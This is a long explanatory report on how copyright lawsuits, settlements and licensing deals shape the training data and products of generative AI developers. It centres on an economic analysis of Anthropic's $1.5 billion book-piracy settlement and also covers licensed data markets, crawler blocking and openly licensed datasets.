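# How lawsuits and private deals change the data and products of AI developers

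## Private deals and the legal threats behind them

Companies that build generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or video on request, train it on very large collections of material that other people made. Many of those people, and the companies that hold their rights, have sued. Judges have decided few of the cases so far. Some developers are still fighting the lawsuits, while others have paid for permission, changed their products or made public promises about how they will behave.

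Universal Music Group's settlement with Udio changed Udio's product and its plans for training data. Udio's model generates songs from written prompts, and Universal, Sony and Warner, the three global music companies, sued over the recordings used to train it. Universal announced its settlement in late 2025. *Bringing Law and Order to the AI Wild West*, an article by the Copyright Alliance, the main US advocacy group for copyright owners, reports that Udio paid compensation and took licences to train on Universal's recordings and songs. Udio also switched off the feature that let users share music outside the service, and planned a subscription product for 2026 with a model retrained only on licensed music from artists who opt in. No judge ruled on whether Udio's original training was lawful.

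### Licences, settlements and voluntary commitments

Private ordering means rules set by contracts, settlements and industry promises instead of by courts or legislatures. These three forms differ mainly in who can hold a developer to the terms.

A licence is permission to use a work on agreed terms, usually for money. Many developers have taken one without facing a lawsuit. Bill Rosenblatt, who teaches music business at New York University, wrote for the think tank CEPA that developers have strategic reasons to sign, since a licence may protect them from future litigation. Disney's agreement with OpenAI, also from late 2025, fits that account. Disney sued the image generator Midjourney and the Chinese developer MiniMax, but it sold OpenAI a three-year licence covering more than 200 characters for short videos and agreed to invest $1 billion in the company. Either party to a licence can sue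 the other for breach, but outsiders generally can't, even when the terms affect them. A developer that goes beyond the permitted use also risks an ordinary infringement claim.

A settlement is an agreement that ends a lawsuit or claim without a final judgment. Its central clause is the release, which lists the claims the plaintiffs give up. The parties can enforce a settlement as a contract, and the judge who had the case can enforce it directly if the order closing the case reserved that power. Many settlements, including Universal's, combine a release for past copying with a licence for future use.

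A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires it to make. Because nobody gave the company anything in return, usually nobody can sue just because the company drops the promise. The US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act, however, when a company's public statements deceive consumers. Companies also include such promises in commercial deals. Alongside their licence, Disney and OpenAI announced a shared commitment to guard against harmful or illegal output and to protect people's rights in their voice and likeness. Whether Disney could enforce that commitment depends on the wording of the contract, and the Copyright Alliance acknowledges that many details of the recent deals remain unknown. A user harmed by Sora, OpenAI's video model, would almost certainly have no claim under the contract.

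### What developers can face suits over

Developers face legal risk as soon as they gather data, before any model exists. Several have been accused of downloading books from shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated copies of books and papers. In May 2026 Elsevier and other publishers, with the novelist Scott Turow, sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The blog post beSpacific's *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book publishers* (2026) reports allegations of torrenting (peer-to-peer downloading) datasets from shadow libraries, scraping the web, training on the results, and stripping out copyright notices. Publishers make separate claims about downloading and training because a developer might win on one and lose on the other. Courts have not settled whether pirating a work for training infringes copyright even if the training itself is lawful.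 In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case that authors brought in California, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to send that question to an appeals court early. He called it difficult and expected a final judgment soon, according to Williams's *AI Litigation Tracker*.

Plaintiffs bring a different set of claims over scraping, the automated copying of web pages. In one US complaint summarised by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the plaintiffs made eleven claims, including breach of contract, unjust enrichment, violations of federal and Californian computer-access laws, larceny, and conspiracy to restrain trade. Plaintiffs add these claims partly because the main defence to copyright infringement does not apply to breaking a website's terms or getting round its access controls. But federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that merely restate a copying complaint, so judges dismiss some of them early.

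Most of the suits centre on the claim that the developer copied protected works to train its model. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, OpenAI and Microsoft answer that their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them, while publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields products competing with their own. Plaintiffs often add a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that the developer removed authors' names and copyright notices from the copies. That claim carries its own damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

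Once a product is on the market, its outputs create further legal risks, since they may too closely resemble a protected song or character, or injure the user. The AI Beacon (2026), an anonymous website whose figures are best taken as rough, counted 49 suits against OpenAI by the spring of 2026, including four California cases over defective design or wrongful death and eight suits that pleaded negligence. Privacy and likeness claims do not depend on copyright. The singer Jason Isbell leads a class action against Suno, Udio's main rival, based on the right of publicity (control over commercial use of one's name, voice or image) and Illinois's biometric privacy law. The Chicks and 15 other plaintiffs joined it in November 2026, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media* page.

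### Fair use

Most of the copyright claims depend on fair use, the US defence that allows some unlicensed copying. Congress listed four factors for judges to weigh in the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. In practice, this often depends on whether the copier made something new or a substitute. The second is the nature of the work, and creative works get more protection than factual ones. The third is how much of the work the defendant took, in quantity and in importance. The fourth is the effect of the use on the work's potential market or value. No formula combines the four, and a developer can lose on one or two and still win.

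That leaves a lot of room for disagreement, and the early decisions differed. In his slides *AI © Litigation*, Contreras (2026) compares three rulings from 2025. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the defence for Ross Intelligence, which had copied a legal publisher's material to build a competing research tool. Judge William Alsup accepted it for Anthropic's training on books but not for the library of pirated copies the company kept. Chhabria accepted it for Meta but stressed that the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. In another case over song lyrics, the music publisher Concord and its co-plaintiffs argue that every factor weighs against Anthropic.

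The next ruling may matter more than any of these. In April 2025 a panel of judges combined a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the New York Times, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and on 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, as Hendrix reports. OpenAI has quoted 20 of the briefs in its favour, including one from the US government (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

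### Why a weak claim can still be expensive

A plaintiff who wins a copyright case may choose statutory damages instead of proven losses and the infringer's profits, as the law professor Christopher Jon Sprigman (2024) explains. The U.S. Code's *Copyrights* (2025) title sets the amount per work: normally $750 to $30,000, up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. Because damages are counted per work, claims over training data can reach enormous sums. Rijo puts the number of works that publishers assert against OpenAI at 10.8 million, which would come to $8.1 billion at the ordinary minimum and $324 billion at the ordinary maximum.

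No court is likely to award anything near the upper figure. Even to get the lower one, the publishers would have to prove infringement of every work and show that they had registered the works in time, which is a condition for statutory damages. The statute also treats all parts of a compilation as one work, so a defendant can argue that a day's newspaper is one work, however many articles it contains. Still, a developer has to plan for a range that starts in the billions, which gives it a reason to pay to remove the risk even if it has a good defence.

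A class action is one lawsuit brought for many people with similar claims, which makes the legal threat credible even when those people could not afford to sue alone. A judge must approve any settlement as fair to the absent class members. Members who do nothing give up the claims the settlement releases, but those who object to its terms can usually opt out and sue on their own. The publisher of the "Chicken Soup for the Soul" books opted out after Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to a class of authors and publishers, and it sued Anthropic and other companies. Bloomberg Law's *'Chicken Soup' Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026) names OpenAI, Google, Meta, Apple, xAI, Perplexity and NVIDIA among the other defendants.

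Outside a class action, a settlement binds only the parties who sign it. Universal and then Warner settled with Udio, but Sony did not and has since filed a second suit. Of the three, only Warner had settled with Suno by the end of August 2026. A settlement also sets no precedent that other judges must follow. In the US federal system, that takes a decision from an appeals court, because a trial judge's opinion can persuade other judges but does not bind them. A developer that settles before an appeal therefore leaves the legal question still open for its competitors, which can disappoint small companies that hoped a richer one would litigate it to the end.

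### How many suits there are

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World keeps the most complete public count of US copyright suits against AI companies. Its *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) counts 139 as of 31 August 2026, more than double the 65 shown on 5 December 2025 in its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025). The defendants now include the companies behind the chatbot Grok, which two publishers and a group of authors sued in three cases over pirated books, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. The United States accounted for 85 of the 112 suits the blog counted worldwide in February 2026.

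The blog's figure of 139 is the number of suits filed, and fewer are pending. It includes cases that have settled or that plaintiffs have dropped, and it counts each case separately even if a court later merges it with others. It also includes some less closely related disputes, such as publishers' suits against shadow libraries and shareholders' suits against company directors.

Only four of the suits on the August map are marked as settled in whole or in part. Several more are marked as voluntarily dismissed, which sometimes hides a private deal, but most are unresolved. These counts give little support to the common view, argued by Kevin Afiesh (2026) in the *UC Law Journal* article *The Pay-to-Train Paradigm*, that most disputes between AI companies and copyright owners end in private settlements. Settlements have been influential because of the size of the sums, the prominence of the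 parties, and the larger number of licences that developers signed with no lawsuit on file.

### Two claims about the deals

Supporters of the deals often claim that they make AI safer. The Copyright Alliance asserts that licences help ensure that a model's output is "safe and less subject to hallucination", meaning less prone to invented facts, but it offers no evidence. "Safe" also means different things to different people. A music label wants to know where the training data came from and whether anyone gave permission for its use. A film studio wants limits on what the product will generate or let users take away. Parents suing over a child's death want a chatbot that responds properly to a person in danger, and Isbell wants control over his own voice. A fair test of the claim has to cover all of these, and success in one area is not evidence of success in another. A song generator trained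 entirely on licensed recordings could still clone a singer's voice without consent.

Critics claim that the deals mainly protect large companies. Afiesh describes a "shadow regulatory system" in which licensing fees and compliance terms favour copyright holders and dominant developers and sideline smaller developers. The digital-rights group EFF sees a similar danger in the lawsuits and warns of a future for AI shaped by "the whims of an oligopoly". Even the Copyright Alliance, which welcomes the deals, says that they give AI companies an advantage over competitors that have no deal.

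Some facts don't fit the claim that private deals entrench large companies. Small companies such as ProRata.ai and Bria were signing licences while the largest developers mostly refused, and the start-up Klay obtained licences from all three global music companies. The claim also depends on a guess about how the cases would have ended without the deals. If courts rejected fair use for training, every developer would need licences, and small ones might be worse off than they are now. If courts accepted it, no developer would need licences for training. The claim depends, too, on whether small developers pay proportionally more than large ones for the same permission.

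## How a lawsuit becomes a price: the Anthropic book settlement

The amount a developer will pay to settle a lawsuit depends mostly on how much it expects to lose by fighting it. Economists have a standard model of this calculation. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers is a good case to apply it to because class settlements need a judge's approval, so most of the terms are public.

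### The range in which a deal is possible

Let p be the chance that the defendant loses, D the damages it would then owe, and C what each side would spend to reach a judgment. A defendant that fights expects to pay pD + C, so it saves money by settling for anything less. Plaintiffs who fight expect to net pD − C, so they gain by accepting anything more. A deal is possible at any sum in between. Suppose a group of authors has an even chance of winning $10 million and each side would spend $1 million on the trial. The defendant should be willing to pay up to $6 million, and the authors should accept anything above $4 million. The sum they agree on depends on patience, information and bargaining skill.

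The two sides rarely agree about p. If the plaintiffs rate their chances more highly than the defendant does, the range shrinks, and it vanishes once the gap between the two estimates, multiplied by D, exceeds the combined costs. In the example, a gap of more than 20 percentage points would rule out a deal. With damages of $1 billion and the same costs, a gap of more than 0.2 points would do so. Companies do settle very large cases, even though this reasoning implies that such cases should be almost impossible to settle.

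Much of the explanation is that both sides dislike risk. The formula treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $72 million as no worse than a certain loss of $7.2 million, but few companies would agree if the larger loss could bankrupt them. Economists often model this by assuming that each further dollar lost hurts more than the last. Under the textbook version, logarithmic utility, a firm worth $100 million would pay up to about $12 million to avoid the one-in-ten chance, before counting legal costs. If the possible loss were $95 million, the expected loss would rise only to $9.5 million, but the firm would pay up to about $26 million. For the same reason, plaintiffs who fear leaving with nothing will accept less than pD − C.

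The threat of ruin doesn't always raise the settlement price, though. A company can't pay more than it has, so a start-up with few assets may as well risk a trial. The threat matters most to a company with a valuable business that couldn't raise the cash for a judgment. Such a company might fail even with a good appeal, since federal courts usually require a losing defendant to post security to delay payment during an appeal.

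### What Anthropic copied and what Alsup ruled

Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, who write novels and narrative non-fiction, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup described the events behind the case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June, he downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library. A year later, Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi).

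For legal reasons, Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on these files, but it kept them. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to get books another way. Turvey wrote to publishers about licences but did not pursue the conversations. Instead, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw away the paper.

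Anthropic asked Alsup to rule that all of this copying was fair use, arguing that it had a single purpose, training. In June 2025 Alsup instead judged the training, the scanning and the pirated library as separate uses.

Alsup found that the training was fair use because Claude's models learned from the books to write something different. The authors did not claim that Claude had ever given a user a copy of their work. They argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books, but Alsup answered that the same complaint could be made about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also found the scanning fair, on the narrower ground that Anthropic had paid for each printed book and replaced it with one digital copy that stayed inside the company.

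Alsup found that all four fair use factors weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic had pirated books it could have bought, and it kept them "forever", including those it had decided never to train on. He doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if it trained on the file immediately and then deleted it. But his decision did not rest on that point, so the question remained open.

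The ruling on piracy was also provisional. Only Anthropic had asked for judgment without a trial, so Alsup had to read any disputed facts in the authors' favour. At trial, the authors would have had to prove those facts to a jury.

### How the class raised the stakes

At that point the case was worth little by a technology company's standards. The pirated files included six books by the three authors, so statutory damages would have come to $900,000 even at the maximum for wilful infringement.

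On 17 July 2025 Alsup certified a class covering the owners of nearly every registered book in the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads. Both collections came with catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs, which helped the plaintiffs' experts identify the books. Their final list had 482,460 works, and the maximum award had grown to about $72 billion.

Anthropic tried to avoid the trial, which Alsup had set for 1 December. It asked Alsup for permission to appeal the fair use ruling early, and it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the class ruling. It also asked both courts to pause the case. Alsup refused the pause on 11 August. Two weeks later, before the Ninth Circuit had acted, the parties signed a term sheet.

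The two sides had failed to reach a deal only a few months earlier. The *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), filed by Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, the law firms that represented the class, describes several unsuccessful mediation sessions around the start of June 2025. Between those sessions and August, Alsup rejected Anthropic's defence for the pirated library, which raised p, and certified the class, which raised D. The timing fits the model well, although both sides had also learned a lot from documents and depositions in the meantime.

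### The arithmetic

The parties had expected the settlement to cover about 500,000 works, at $3,000 each. The final list was shorter, which raised the payment per work. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup issues opinion on preliminary approval of class action settlement* (2025) quotes Alsup's revised figure of about $3,100. The table compares that payment with the awards a jury could have made.

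| Outcome | Per work | For 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic wins | nothing | nothing |
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| **Settlement** | **about $3,100** | **$1.5 billion** |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Wilful maximum | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is about four times the ordinary minimum award and about 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. Suppose a trial could end in only two ways, with an award of $750 a work or one of $150,000 a work. If q is the chance of the higher award, the expected award equals the settlement when 72.4q + 0.36(1 − q) = 1.5, in billions of dollars, so q is about 1.6%.

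That number is illustrative, because it depends on the outcomes one assumes. If the alternative to the maximum is an outright win for Anthropic, q rises to 2.1%. If the worst award a jury would make is $30,000 a work, the chance of it is about 8%. The $1.5 billion also matches a 20% chance that Anthropic wins, a 70% chance of $750 a work and a 10% chance of about $26,000 a work. If Anthropic paid extra to avoid the risk, it had in mind lower chances of a large award than these.

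A $72 billion award would probably not have survived. In the *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Alsup noted that a judge could cut an award that grossly exceeded the evidence. Appeals would also have followed. Anthropic could still have persuaded the jury that it reasonably believed its copying was fair, which would have allowed damages as low as $200 a work.

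Legal costs, which set the width of the bargaining range in the simple model, hardly matter here. The class's lawyers valued their time, including work they expected to do up to February 2027, at $27 million, and Anthropic may have spent more. But if the two sides disagreed by one percentage point about the chance of the maximum award, their valuations of the case would differ by $720 million. The two sides could agree because both had reason to fear a trial, the authors because they might get nothing and Anthropic because of what it might owe.

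Anthropic's own view of how close it was to ruin isn't public. *Judge Pauses Anthropic’s $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, put the company's potential liability in the hundreds of billions of dollars, several times too high for the works that finally qualified. The payment schedule is better evidence that cash was a concern, since the parties tied two of the four instalments to Anthropic's fundraising.

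### What the parties agreed

Anthropic had to pay $300 million within days of preliminary approval and another $300 million within days of final approval. Two instalments of $450 million, with interest, are due by 25 September 2026 and 25 September 2027, or sooner if Anthropic completes large funding rounds. It had completed the first such round by March 2026, so $750 million, including the first of these instalments, became payable soon after final approval. Money that owners don't claim does not go back to Anthropic.

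A book qualifies only if it appears on the agreed list of works. To be listed, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Owners of unlisted books keep all their claims, but most can't claim statutory damages because they didn't register in time, and a suit over one pirated copy would cost them far more than it could recover.

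The release covers only listed works and conduct before 25 August 2025. Class members give up claims over the downloading and over Anthropic's copying for training, but keep any claim that Claude's past or future output infringes their work. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* (2025), from a US non-profit that represents authors, points out that the release is broader than the piracy claim that was heading for trial. If a higher court later rejects Alsup's view of training, class members still can't sue over past training on these books. The settlement contains no licence, so they have not given permission for any future training.

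Anthropic must destroy the LibGen and PiLiMi files, and every copy made from them, within 30 days of final judgment, unless it is legally required to preserve them. The requirement doesn't cover Anthropic's models. One objector, Hale, wanted Anthropic to delete those too, but the court treated that as outside the scope of the settlement.

Whether Anthropic used the pirated books to train Claude is less clear than news reports suggest. The Associated Press (2026) described the settlement as compensating authors for Anthropic's use of pirated copies to train the chatbot. In the settlement, Anthropic states that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. Alsup had found in 2025 that Anthropic used portions of both collections to train some models. Both can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially. Outsiders cannot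 check this, and Anthropic's statement does not mention Books3, which the class also did not cover.

The class's lawyers had promised not to ask for more than 25% of the fund. They first requested 20%, or $300 million, and then cut the request to 12.5%. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case from Alsup, thought 12.5% would be a windfall. She awarded $101.6 million, which is just under 7% of the fund and 3.75 times the value of the lawyers' hours. Her reduction from 12.5% added about $195 to the payment for each claimed book. Bartz, Graeber and Johnson, two of them through their companies, each asked for $50,000 for their work on the case and received $15,000.

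Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, a post on a blog that warns authors about bad deals in publishing, reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation of what remains for the owners. After fees, expenses and a reserve for administration, about $1.38 billion is left for 440,490 claimed works, or $3,127 each before interest. That is slightly more than the headline figure because nobody claimed the other 42,000 works.

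Many authors will get half of the payment for their book. Except for educational books, the claim form splits the money evenly between author and publisher by default, on the grounds that most publishing contracts do the same. Claimants can ask for a different split, and a court-appointed official settles disputes. Writer Beware reports much bitterness among authors about the split, and calculates that Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stands to receive about $21 million.

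### Claims, objections and appeals

Owners claimed 91.3% of the listed works by 16 April 2026. Writer Beware cites estimates that participation in class actions averages below 10%. Publishers with thousands of titles had good reason to file, and $3,000 is far more than members of most class actions stand to gain. Valid opt-outs covered 1,802 works, or 0.37%.

In the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), signed on 20 July, Judge Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected every objection to the settlement. The judge counted 54 "objections or comments", a few of which supported the deal. Pawlak (2026) counts 53 objections in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, written for the Textbook and Academic Authors Association.

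Objectors most often complained that $3,000 was too little when the law allows up to $150,000. Martínez-Olguín replied that they had not weighed the risk of losing, and that a multibillion-dollar verdict might have been overturned on appeal because courts have questioned whether such awards to large classes violate due process. Some objectors also argued that the sum was too small to deter a company of Anthropic's value. The judge's answer about risk does not really address that argument, but a judge reviewing a class settlement has to ask whether it is fair to the class, which is a separate question from deterrence.

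Other objectors wanted the settlement to cover more works. Eight Italian publishers were among those who challenged the registration requirement, which critics called unfair to foreign and independent authors. Martínez-Olguín held that people outside the class have no standing to object and lose nothing, because they keep their claims. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the most substantial objections came from people outside the class. The judge also rejected requests for a licensing scheme, credit to authors in Claude's answers and an end to book scanning, as beyond what the settlement could provide.

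By 2 September 2026 there were three notices of appeal, according to Writer Beware. Two came from law firms outside the appointed class counsel that want a share of the fees. The third came from a class member and challenges the registration requirement, the size of the payments and the fees. It arrived on 31 August, after the ordinary deadline of 19 August, and the court told the class member to refile it in the proper form. The fee disputes may not delay payments, but an appeal against the approval could, because the money goes out only after that appeal ends. Without such an appeal, owners would receive roughly 70% in a first round and the rest after Anthropic's last instalment.

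### A price for piracy

Anthropic owed this money because of how it got the books. Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, so the class could expect no money for it unless a higher court disagreed. The class consisted of people whose books Anthropic had downloaded, and Anthropic pays the same amount for each listed work, whether or not it trained a model on it.

At the hearing on preliminary approval, Alsup remarked that Anthropic could lawfully have bought used copies for $1 each and scanned them, so damages might have been "$1 or $5 or $10" a book. At $10 each, the listed works would have cost less than $5 million. The settlement is about 300 times that. Part of it buys protection against a reversal of the ruling on training, but nobody has valued that part separately, so $3,100 a book is a poor guide to what a training licence is worth. Whether settlements count as evidence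 of a licensing market is a separate legal question.

There is little sign so far that $3,000 has become a going rate. Universal and Warner settled with Udio soon afterwards, but the companies did not publish what Udio paid. The clearest reaction has come from owners who think $3,000 is too low. Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits. The publisher of "Chicken Soup for the Soul" had already done so, and lawyers outside the case had campaigned for owners to opt out. For owners with a registered book in a pirated collection, the settlement probably gives a minimum to bargain up from.

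The $3,100 figure transfers badly to other kinds of case. It would come to about $33 billion for the 10.8 million works that publishers are suing OpenAI over, but the main dispute there is over training, which Alsup found to be fair use, and a judge may count a whole newspaper issue as one work. Anthropic's price came from a rejected defence, a certified class, a list of registered books and a trial little more than three months away. A plaintiff who lacks any of these has a smaller p or D, and so a weaker claim to $3,100.

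Judges may use the settlement's payment per work more than negotiators do. Judge Alsup defended the settlement partly by comparing it with Google's proposed settlement over its scanned books, which another judge rejected. He found that Anthropic's payment per work was about ten times higher. The next judge who has to decide whether a book settlement is fair can compare it with Anthropic's.

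## How deals change what developers collect, keep and disclose

Anthropic changed where it got its books before the authors sued it. It hired Turvey in February 2024 to find a lawful source, six months before their suit, so neither the suit nor the deal can have caused the change. Fear of a suit probably did, given that the company had legal doubts about pirated books and authors had been suing OpenAI and Meta since mid-2023. But it took a settlement to make Anthropic delete the files it already had.

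### Bought and scanned books

Filings that the court unsealed in January 2026 revealed more about the scanning. Anthropic called it Project Panama and intended to "destructively scan all the books in the world", according to Tech Brew (2026), which drew on a Washington Post report. Saueurs (2026), in *Project Panama*, describes machines slicing the spines off books in American warehouses. Landymore, in *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted*, quotes an internal line, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Landymore takes this as fear of a public backlash, which is plausible because Anthropic had chosen this method to lower its legal risk.

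The books are cut up because loose pages go through a scanner much faster than a bound volume. In a 2025 order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found the scanning to be fair use, partly because the paper copies were destroyed. A developer that kept both the paper books and the scans could not be sure of the same result.

The ruling also gives developers less reason to license books. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that HarperCollins licensed titles for AI training at $5,000 each, split equally with the author. At that rate, a million titles would cost $5 billion. Anthropic bought millions of printed books for "many millions of dollars", a tiny fraction of that price per book. Authors earn nothing from second-hand sales. Alsup noted that another large technology company soon signed a licence with a major publisher,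 so licences were available. Legal risk moved Anthropic from pirated books to the cheapest source it thought lawful, which paid authors little or nothing.

### Licensed data

Other developers, particularly Anthropic's rivals, have bought a lot of licensed material. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, report about 280 content deals between rights holders and AI companies as of April 2026. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mapped 78 training-data deals from public announcements, company filings and press reports. In the largest deals, the buyer typically pays a fixed fee for access over a set period, while the owner keeps the rights and can usually sell the same data to others. Only 7 of the 24 major deals they examined pay the people who created the material. The others pay only intermediaries, such as publishers and the platforms where users post.

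A buyer can't tell by inspecting a dataset whether the seller had the right to license it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this problem legal opacity and count it among the main obstacles to a standard market in data. Contracts usually address it with a warranty, in this case the seller's promise that it owns the material or has permission to license it for training. If the promise is false, the buyer can claim damages. The seller may also give an indemnity, a promise to cover the buyer's legal costs and damages. These clauses shift the cost of a mistake to the seller, but the real owner can still sue the developer, because copyright infringement does not require intent. The buyer also can't recover more than the seller is able to pay, which may be little if the seller is a small data broker.

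A licence with an end date needs terms for what happens after it expires. Deleting the licensed files is easy, but a developer that had to withdraw a model trained on them could lose its main product. Developers therefore have a strong reason to insist on keeping finished models after the licence ends, and an owner who wants something else has to bargain for it. Most data contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how often owners succeed or how common warranties are.

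Lawsuits explain only part of this market. Jurcys and Fenwick say developers take licences because lawful access reduces legal risk and because the data is more reliable and of higher quality. The kind of data bought helps to distinguish these reasons. When a developer pays for text it could have scraped, it is mostly buying permission. But it would have to pay for access to a private archive or a live feed even if every court held training to be fair use. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that developers have turned to private sources because they are running out of public data.

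Demand for new, made-to-order data has even less to do with copyright. Mercor, a company that hires experts to write training material for AI developers, had reached annual revenue of about $450 million. Books, too, were in demand for the quality of their writing. Anthropic's records show that it valued them for "good writing" of the kind an editor would approve. Alsup noted that Anthropic could have paid staff writers to produce examples instead, but at a higher cost.

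### Blocked crawlers

Website owners have made scraping harder. For decades they have used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, to stay away, but crawlers can ignore the request. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also started testing a scheme that lets sites charge crawlers for each page.

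The legal effect of an opt-out depends on the jurisdiction. EU copyright law has an exception for commercial text and data mining, but only where the developer has lawful access and the owner has not opted out in a machine-readable form. US law has no such rule, although a developer that bypasses a technical block may face claims to which fair use is no defence. Site owners probably block crawlers less because of lawsuits than because crawlers use up server capacity and send back few readers. Blocking has a similar effect on the data market in either case, because owners can only sell access that they are able to refuse.

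### Openly licensed text

Some researchers avoid the problem by training only on text that anyone may reuse, because its copyright has expired or its owner released it under an open licence. The clearest legal reason to do this is that researchers who want others to repeat their work need to publish their training data, while a company can keep its data private, and publishing a copy is riskier than making one. Copyright owners have used takedown notices to remove the Pile, a widely used public dataset that included Books3. *The German Commons* (Schweter and Genêt, 2025) explains that republishing web text without consent infringes copyright and that nobody can obtain consent from every author on the web. Its dataset instead contains 154 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of openly licensed German text.

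*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a larger collection, 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, and two language models trained on it, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They perform about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with a similar computing budget. This shows that openly licensed text can produce a working model. But the Llama models date from 2023, so the comparison is little evidence of whether such text could produce a model as capable as the strongest of 2026.

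*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) reports a fairer test, in which the same kind of model was trained on different datasets. Models trained on the Common Pile's data or on Common Corpus, another open collection, did worse than those trained on any of the carefully filtered web datasets, at every size tested. A third collection, MixtureVitae, came close to FineWeb-Edu, one of the web datasets. The table gives the scores of models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens.

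| Test | MixtureVitae (permissive licences) | FineWeb-Edu (filtered web text) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| CommonSenseQA, everyday knowledge | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Average of the other nine tests | 0.59 | 0.64 |

MixtureVitae nearly matches FineWeb-Edu overall only because it does much better on the two tests that favour training on instruction-like text. It trails on the average of the other nine. The choice and mixture of texts therefore matter as well as their legal status, and developers may be able to close some of the gap by selecting texts better. The models tested were small, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would grow or shrink in models of commercial size. Commercial practice has changed little. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, conclude that most large-scale training still uses text collected in bulk with little regard for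 licences.

### What destroying a dataset achieves

Anthropic must certify in writing that it has destroyed the pirated files, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Once the files are gone, Anthropic can't train on them again and nobody can leak or steal them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California counted the destruction among the settlement's "forward-looking protections".

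The court entered final judgment on 20 July 2026, which started the 30-day period for destroying the files. However, Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that any legal duty to preserve the files takes priority. Anthropic may therefore have to keep some of them as evidence until the suits by owners who opted out have ended.

Deleting the files does not change any model already trained on them. As Alsup described the process, engineers make a working copy of a book, remove page numbers and other clutter, and convert the result into tokens, which the training program copies many times. Training uses these tokens to adjust the model's parameters, or weights, which stay the same when the book and its copies are deleted. This may matter little in Anthropic's case, if the company is right that it never released a commercial model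 trained on LibGen or PiLiMi. But if a developer did train its product on pirated books, destroying the files would leave the product intact.

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that nothing a developer does to a finished model can cure an infringement committed while training it. This includes filtering its outputs and machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Even if these techniques worked perfectly and the model answered as if it had never seen the disputed data, they say, the developer would still be liable because infringement is complete at the moment of copying, though the penalty might be lower.

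They add that the weights may themselves be an unlawful copy. US law treats a work as copied if it is fixed in a stable form from which people can perceive it, with a machine's help if necessary, and researchers have extracted training data from finished models. A filter hides such material without removing it from the weights. However, the claim that the weights are a copy seems to conflict with their assumption about unlearning. If a model behaves exactly like one that never saw a book, it is hard to see how anyone could recover the book from it.

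Utsunomiya and colleagues' third point is that unlawful data may have brought a product to market sooner, and deleting the data does not take that lead away. If a developer that is caught only has to delete its files and pay an affordable sum, it may be rational to copy first. They therefore want remedies that can apply to the model. One precedent is the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app company, which required it to delete the algorithms it had built from users' photos.

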